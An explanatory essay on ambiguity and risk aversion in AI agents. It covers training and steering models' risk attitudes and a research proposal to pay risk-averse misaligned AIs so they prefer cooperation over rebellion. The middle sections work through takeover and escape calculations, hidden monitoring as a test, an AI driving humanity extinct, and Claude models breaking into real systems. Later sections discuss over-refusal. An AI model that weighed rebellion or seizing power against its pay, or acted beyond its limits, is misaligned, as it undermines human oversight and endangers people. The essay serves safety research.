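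Vague reassurance, as well as doubt, might be used to exploit an ambiguity-averse agent. In *Signaling Probabilities in Ambiguity*, Vinogradov and Makhlouf report five experiments with people, which yielded 1,182 usable responses. They told some participants that 12 hypothetical people before them had chosen the ambiguous urn, which reveals nothing definite about the chance of winning. Ambiguity-averse people were more likely than ambiguity-neutral people to react to such vague news, perhaps because it made the odds feel less ambiguous. The difference shrank when the news contained information about the odds, such as that 12 out of 20 people had won. A model with a fixed set of priors would not predict a reaction to the vaguer message, because the message doesn't change the worst case. The equivalent for a software agent might be a notice that thousands of other agents have installed a tool.

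Researchers could test a model for dynamic inconsistency by giving it the trader's offers and having it decide what to do after each announcement, in some runs before hearing the announcement and in others only afterward. A model that plans to keep "black or yellow" but later pays to give it up is open to the same loss as the maxmin agent.

### When refusing protects the agent

People who offer bets often know something about the odds. Suppose one of two tennis players has a 90% chance of winning, but the agent doesn't know which. A stranger offers the agent a bet on one of them that pays $12 if that player wins and loses $10 otherwise. With a 50% chance of winning, the bet is worth $1 on average. But if the stranger knows who is better and offers bets only on the weaker player, the agent wins just 10% of the time and loses $7.80 on average.

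A maxmin agent refuses because the player might be the weaker one. A Bayesian agent can also refuse, if it considers why the stranger is offering the bet. If a share *q* of strangers are informed in this way and the rest choose a player at random, the chance of winning is 0.5 − 0.4*q*, so the bet is worth taking only if fewer than about 11% of strangers are informed. The maxmin agent gives up an expected gain if the share is below that threshold, but above it does as well as the Bayesian agent without having to estimate *q*.

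Al-Najjar and Weinstein, like Chen, trace Ellsberg's choices to an everyday habit of wariness, which they think people misapply to urns nobody is manipulating. If the person paying the prizes could fill the urn after seeing the bet, "black" would never win, and "red or yellow" would win only a third of the time. Even a bettor who follows expected utility would then choose "red" over "black" and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". They also cite work by Ozdenoren and Peck in which apparent changes of mind make sense if an opponent may be able to alter the urn more than once.

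Siniscalchi doubts that a misapplied habit can explain the findings of so many experiments across countries and age groups. Attempts to remove suspicion from the experiments, including Chen's, gave mixed results. But the habit can be useful outside experiments even if it explains only part of the aversion seen in them.

Ambiguity aversion may be especially useful to an agent with limited time and computing power. An ideal reasoner could assign a probability to every motive an opponent might have, and would have no need for ambiguity aversion. A real agent that imitates this with a single number may do worse than one that keeps a range, because the number could be badly wrong. A range of 10% to 20% is often enough to make a decision, and when it isn't, the agent can consider whether a better estimate is worth the effort. Refusing a bet when the other side may know more spares the agent from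 having to work out exactly what they know.

A preference for known odds hurts an agent when the other side is equally ignorant. Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite Zeckhauser's suggestion that typical investors are too cautious in such cases, but not cautious enough when the other side is likely to be better informed. Zeckhauser advises comparing one's own knowledge with the other party's, which an agent that simply prefers known odds doesn't do.

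### Who controls the information, and can the agent commit?

The value of ambiguity aversion depends on what the other party controls and on whether the agent can keep to a plan.

| What the other party can do | Agent that reconsiders after each message | Agent that keeps to its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and knows no more than the agent | misses some good bets | misses fewer, because some bets balance each other |
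| Knows or sets the odds, and profits if the agent loses | refusing protects it | refusing protects it |
| Chooses which true facts to reveal, and when | can lose money whatever happens | avoids that loss if it foresaw the messages |
| Plants false reports about the alternatives | easy to steer | easy to steer |

Ambiguity aversion can protect an agent, but it can also expose it to manipulation. If a vendor offers an unusually good price on an untested tool, an averse agent will hesitate, which is useful because the vendor may know something the agent doesn't. But if the vendor also posts doubts about a competing tool, the agent may avoid that tool even though it is better. To handle both cases, the agent has to consider who made each claim and who would profit if the agent acted on it.

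## Can a model's attitude to ambiguity be set, and who should choose it?

Developers can make an agent avoid or seek out unfamiliar options by choosing what happens when it encounters them in training. Researchers have shown this in small simulated worlds. In language models, they have mostly worked on changing attitudes to risk, and those changes carry over only partly to new kinds of decisions.

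### Training an agent to respond to missing information

The most direct method comes from Grau-Moya and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind. They used meta-learning, which trains an agent with a memory on many related tasks so that it can quickly learn a new one. This normally produces an agent that acts like a Bayesian and treats a guess based on no evidence just like a known chance. To make the agent react to missing information, they built it from two parts:

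- **A committee.** Twenty neural networks, each with a different random starting point, learned to choose between two urns of ten marbles. A green marble paid 1, a red one cost 1 and a white one paid nothing. The trained networks agree about urns that hold only these colours. They disagree about urns with a new colour, because nothing in their training settled what it is worth.
- **A decision-maker.** Another network made the final choice. It didn't see the marbles, only the average of the committee's valuations and how widely they varied. It trained on urns that also held blue marbles, which the committee had never seen, so it learned what tends to happen when the committee disagrees.

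An agent's attitude to ambiguity depends on the payoff for blue marbles in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues tried payoffs of −1, 0, 1 and 2, then tested the agents with yellow marbles, which were new to both parts. Each agent chose between an urn of worthless white marbles and an urn that might include yellow ones. As the number of yellow marbles grew, agents trained with a payoff of −1 chose the white urn more often, while those trained with a high payoff chose it less often.

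The effect also appeared when agents had to learn the urns' contents over 20 draws, and when they walked around a simulated room collecting marbles. In the room, agents that had had bad experiences with novelty collected fewer of the unfamiliar grey marbles. They also collected slightly fewer of the valuable green ones, because avoiding the grey marbles made the green ones harder to reach.

These agents may have learned a belief instead of an attitude. An agent that expects unfamiliar marbles to lose money will avoid them even if it doesn't dislike unknown odds. Offering a bet against the yellow marbles, with the payoffs reversed, would distinguish the two explanations, as betting on both colours does in Ellsberg's problem.

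If the decision-maker could also see the marbles, it could be cautious in some situations and bold in others. But it might then learn to ignore the committee, which would leave it with no warning when it met something new. Grau-Moya and colleagues left this problem for future work.

They produced risk aversion separately, by making bad outcomes more likely during training. The training environment multiplied each outcome's probability by *e*^(β*V*), where *V* is the agent's estimate of the outcome's value, and rescaled the results to sum to 1. With β = −1, the agent loses a fair coin flip to win or lose 1 about 88% of the time, so it learns to prefer a guaranteed 0.

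### Changing a language model's attitude to risk

Later work on language models has mostly aimed at risk, apart from a few attempts to shift choices in Ellsberg's problems with prompts or induced sadness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to have a chosen degree of risk aversion. The model picked between investment portfolios with a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. The target value of each portfolio was

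μ − β × (μ² + σ²),

where a larger β means more risk aversion. Training adjusted the model until the gap between its internal scores for the answers "A" and "B" was proportional to the gap in value between the two portfolios.

Suppose one portfolio returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 45. At β = 0.0045 the portfolios are worth 4.4 and 2.2, so the model should choose the first. At β = 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, it should choose the second.

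Buchanan and Foster trained one model for each of these two values of β. On portfolio pairs outside the training data, the models' choices implied values of 0.00456 and 0.000087. The paper reports that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they fall just outside. The misses are small, and both implied values are well below the original model's 0.009. However, the new pairs came from the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that the attitude would hold for other decisions.

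Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, changed Gemma 2 9B's internal activations as it answered, without changing its weights. They first had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles, each time keeping the gamble it picked and replacing the other, so the gambles it preferred remained in the comparisons longer. They then found the direction in its activations that best predicted these preferences. Shifting the activations along this direction made the model choose more risky options, and shifting them the opposite way made it more cautious.

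The effect carried over to some quite different tasks, such as rating the danger of cheating on an exam. But the push worked best at layer 39 of the network for gambles and at layer 8 for danger ratings, so a setting tuned on one task may not be best for another.

Developers may also be changing these attitudes by accident. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk averse. Prompts did not remove the added caution, which also affected the models' economic forecasts.

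### Paying a risk-averse AI not to rebel

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes risk aversion as a safeguard against misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. The paper suggests paying AIs for their work and training them to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that they prefer a modest payment to a gamble on seizing power.

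The proposed form is constant absolute risk aversion, with a utility function such as

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility never rises above 1, and $1,000 already brings it to 0.99995, so the AI has almost nothing to gain from owning the universe instead. The AI also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars for cooperating. Rebellion has an expected utility of at most 0.5, and cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)). A payment of $394 is enough to make cooperation better, whereas a risk-neutral AI would require nearly the whole universe. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day.

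An AI can also be too risk averse. It might steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of working for a 51% chance of $394. But a wide range of risk aversion would work. Even an AI 10,000 times less risk averse, and so almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, would accept $3.94 million.

Current models are far less averse to risk than the proposal calls for. An AI with the utility function above would consider $69 as good as an even chance of $20 million or nothing. But Mikaelson and colleagues found that when a gamble's average payoff was $10 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up only about 15% of it to avoid the risk.

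Developers can train models on small gambles but not on real chances to seize power, so the attitude learned in training has to carry over to much higher stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). With the best methods, training on low-stakes gambles raised the share of cautious choices at astronomically high stakes from 2% to about 70%. That is a large increase, but the model still failed to choose cautiously about 30% of the time, which is too often for a reliable safeguard.

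In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead described the attitude in a written character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model given this description guided the training of a copy without it. The researchers then changed the test format, for example by making the model act through a software tool or by replacing numerical odds with words like "likely".

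On two Qwen models, the best of twelve descriptions led to the intended choice in 90% and 95% of the changed questions, compared with 46% to 57% for training directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, however, training on gambles worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down good gambles whenever the choice was close. All four models became more inclined to favour immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

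The questions with verbal odds come closest to ambiguity, since "likely" doesn't give an exact chance. But they tested whether risk aversion persisted when the odds were put into words, and did not measure matching probabilities.

Even if the training works, the AI is cautious only about its own resources. An AI that wants a safe income may still run a dangerous command for a user if its pay doesn't depend on the result. Forethought considers this separation useful because developers could pay a risk-averse AI so that it takes sensible risks with other people's money, much as hedge funds do with traders.

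### Objections to the proposal

The deal fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that the proposal would remove early warnings, since AIs would rebel only once nobody could stop them. The reply was that a paid AI could reveal its misalignment, which would warn people without the damage of a failed takeover.

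A commenter on *Risk-Averse AIs* on the online forum LessWrong doubted that a paid confession would alarm people as much as an actual attempt. The reply was that anyone with access to the AI could test it by giving it money, promising that it would face no consequences, and telling it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned AI would spend the money on something else. This test works only if the AI believes the promise.

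On the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* asked whether rewarding AIs for revealing misalignment would encourage them to become misaligned, or to pretend to be. The reply was that the AI is paid first and its spending then provides the evidence, so misalignment earns nothing extra.

A more serious problem is that a very risk-averse AI may go to extremes to avoid a catastrophe. Forethought gives the example of an AI that cares only about human welfare and tries to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. It concludes that developers shouldn't combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints, and that such risk aversion fits better with an AI that follows instructions within limits.

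### If the AI is also averse to ambiguity

Forethought's calculations give the AI a single probability for each outcome. A maxmin AI, which plans for the worst odds, would place less value on both a vague promise and an uncertain rebellion. The table shows the payment an AI with the same utility function would need. In every row, its best estimate is a 70% chance of being paid and a 50% chance of a successful rebellion.

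| Possible chance of being paid | Possible chance of successful rebellion | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 70% | exactly 50% | $126 |
| 60% to 80% | 20% to 80% | $41 |
| 60% to 80% | 45% to 55% | $139 |
| 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% | no payment is enough |

Ambiguity aversion makes it easier to pay an AI not to rebel when the AI knows less about its chances of rebelling successfully than about its chances of being paid. Hidden monitoring would help, because the AI couldn't rule out that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test. But the AI may well know less about whether the developer will pay. Forethought notes that developers control almost everything an AI sees, and that other people will probably make AIs fake offers. Legally binding commitments and a long record of payments would therefore matter more for an ambiguity-averse AI, because they could raise the lowest chance of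 payment that it considers plausible.

An outsider could also break the deal without offering the AI anything, by spreading reports of broken promises until the AI no longer trusted the developer. An AI that looks further ahead may see a future under human control as full of unknowns and a successful takeover as a way to remove them. Forethought considers a similar worry about risk, that an AI might seize power to make the long run less variable, and argues that a slightly higher payment would outweigh this motive. That argument relies on known probabilities, so it doesn't show that such a payment would be enough for an ambiguity-averse AI.

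Adding ambiguity aversion would also weaken one of Forethought's reasons for choosing constant absolute risk aversion. An AI with this kind of risk aversion still maximises expected utility, so traders can't drain its money through a series of swaps. An ambiguity-averse AI has this protection only if it sticks to its plans.

### Whose attitude should the agent follow?

An agent working for someone else could follow that person's attitude to ambiguity, a cautious default, or a rule that becomes stricter as the stakes rise. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss the same choice for attitudes to risk in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They note that most people are at least moderately risk averse but differ considerably in how much. An agent with one fixed attitude will therefore often act in ways its user wouldn't.

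To match an agent's attitude to its user's, a developer could train the agent to imitate the user's choices, describe the user's attitude in a prompt, or build a model that predicts what the user would prefer. Clatterbuck and colleagues evaluate all three and argue that some methods of finding out people's attitudes are much more reliable than others. Attitudes to ambiguity would be harder to find out, because the same person may avoid unknown odds for likely gains and seek them for unlikely ones. An agent couldn't infer how its user feels about untested software from a few questions about urns.

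Adopting the user's attitude to ambiguity makes most sense when only the user bears the risk. If someone wants to try an experimental program on their own spare laptop, the agent has little reason to be more cautious than they are. If the program could damage a database that hundreds of other people rely on, the agent should consider those people's interests too. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents, including those that faithfully copy reckless users, may threaten society, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm.

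A cautious default protects other people, but it can waste a lot of effort. Suppose an unfamiliar tool saves 10 minutes on a task when it works and takes 30 minutes to undo when it fails. The agent's best estimate of the failure rate is 5%, but it can't rule out 30%. On average, the tool saves 8 minutes per task if the rate is 5% and loses 2 if it is 30%, so a maxmin agent refuses it. If the best estimate is right, refusing the tool on 1,000 such tasks wastes about 133 hours, though a few dozen trials would have shown whether the estimate was right.

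Making the agent stricter at high stakes may not require changing its attitude. Under Ellsberg's milder rule, an agent that gives equal weight to the best estimate and the worst case would value the tool at 3 minutes per task and use it. The same agent would refuse the tool if a failure took two hours to undo, because the larger loss lowers the worst-case value. The agent needs only a reasonable idea of how bad each outcome would be.

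Language models have had trouble adjusting to the stakes even when the prompt states them. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested six models on questions they could answer or refuse, with set scores for right and wrong answers. When right answers earned nothing and wrong ones lost a point, the models should always have refused, but they refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When even random guessing would have earned points on average, they still refused some questions. Making these models more cautious overall might reduce answers when they should refuse, but would probably increase refusals when they should answer.

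### Different rules for different actions

Developers can set different rules for different types of action rather than rely on one fixed attitude to ambiguity. The strictest rule would require a person's approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a company's records, however confident the agent was. Where possible, software outside the model should enforce this rule, for example by denying the agent permission to delete backups. An agent can be wrong about what is reversible, just as the Claude models that broke into real systems were wrong about being in a simulation.

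The agent can explore freely where people can undo its mistakes, for example by testing commands on isolated copies of files. Developers would still need to limit the total damage, because a thousand small mistakes can take a long time to repair.

For everything in between, the agent can ask when it is unsure, if the answer is likely to prevent more harm than the interruption causes. Failures with the unfamiliar tool waste an average of 1.5 minutes per task, so a question that takes someone five minutes each time isn't worth asking. If a failure took 100 hours to repair, the same 5% chance of failure would mean an average loss of five hours, and the agent should ask.

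The person also has to know enough to answer and be available in time. In case they aren't available, they can decide in advance which emergency steps the agent may take, such as copying records from a failing system to a second machine.
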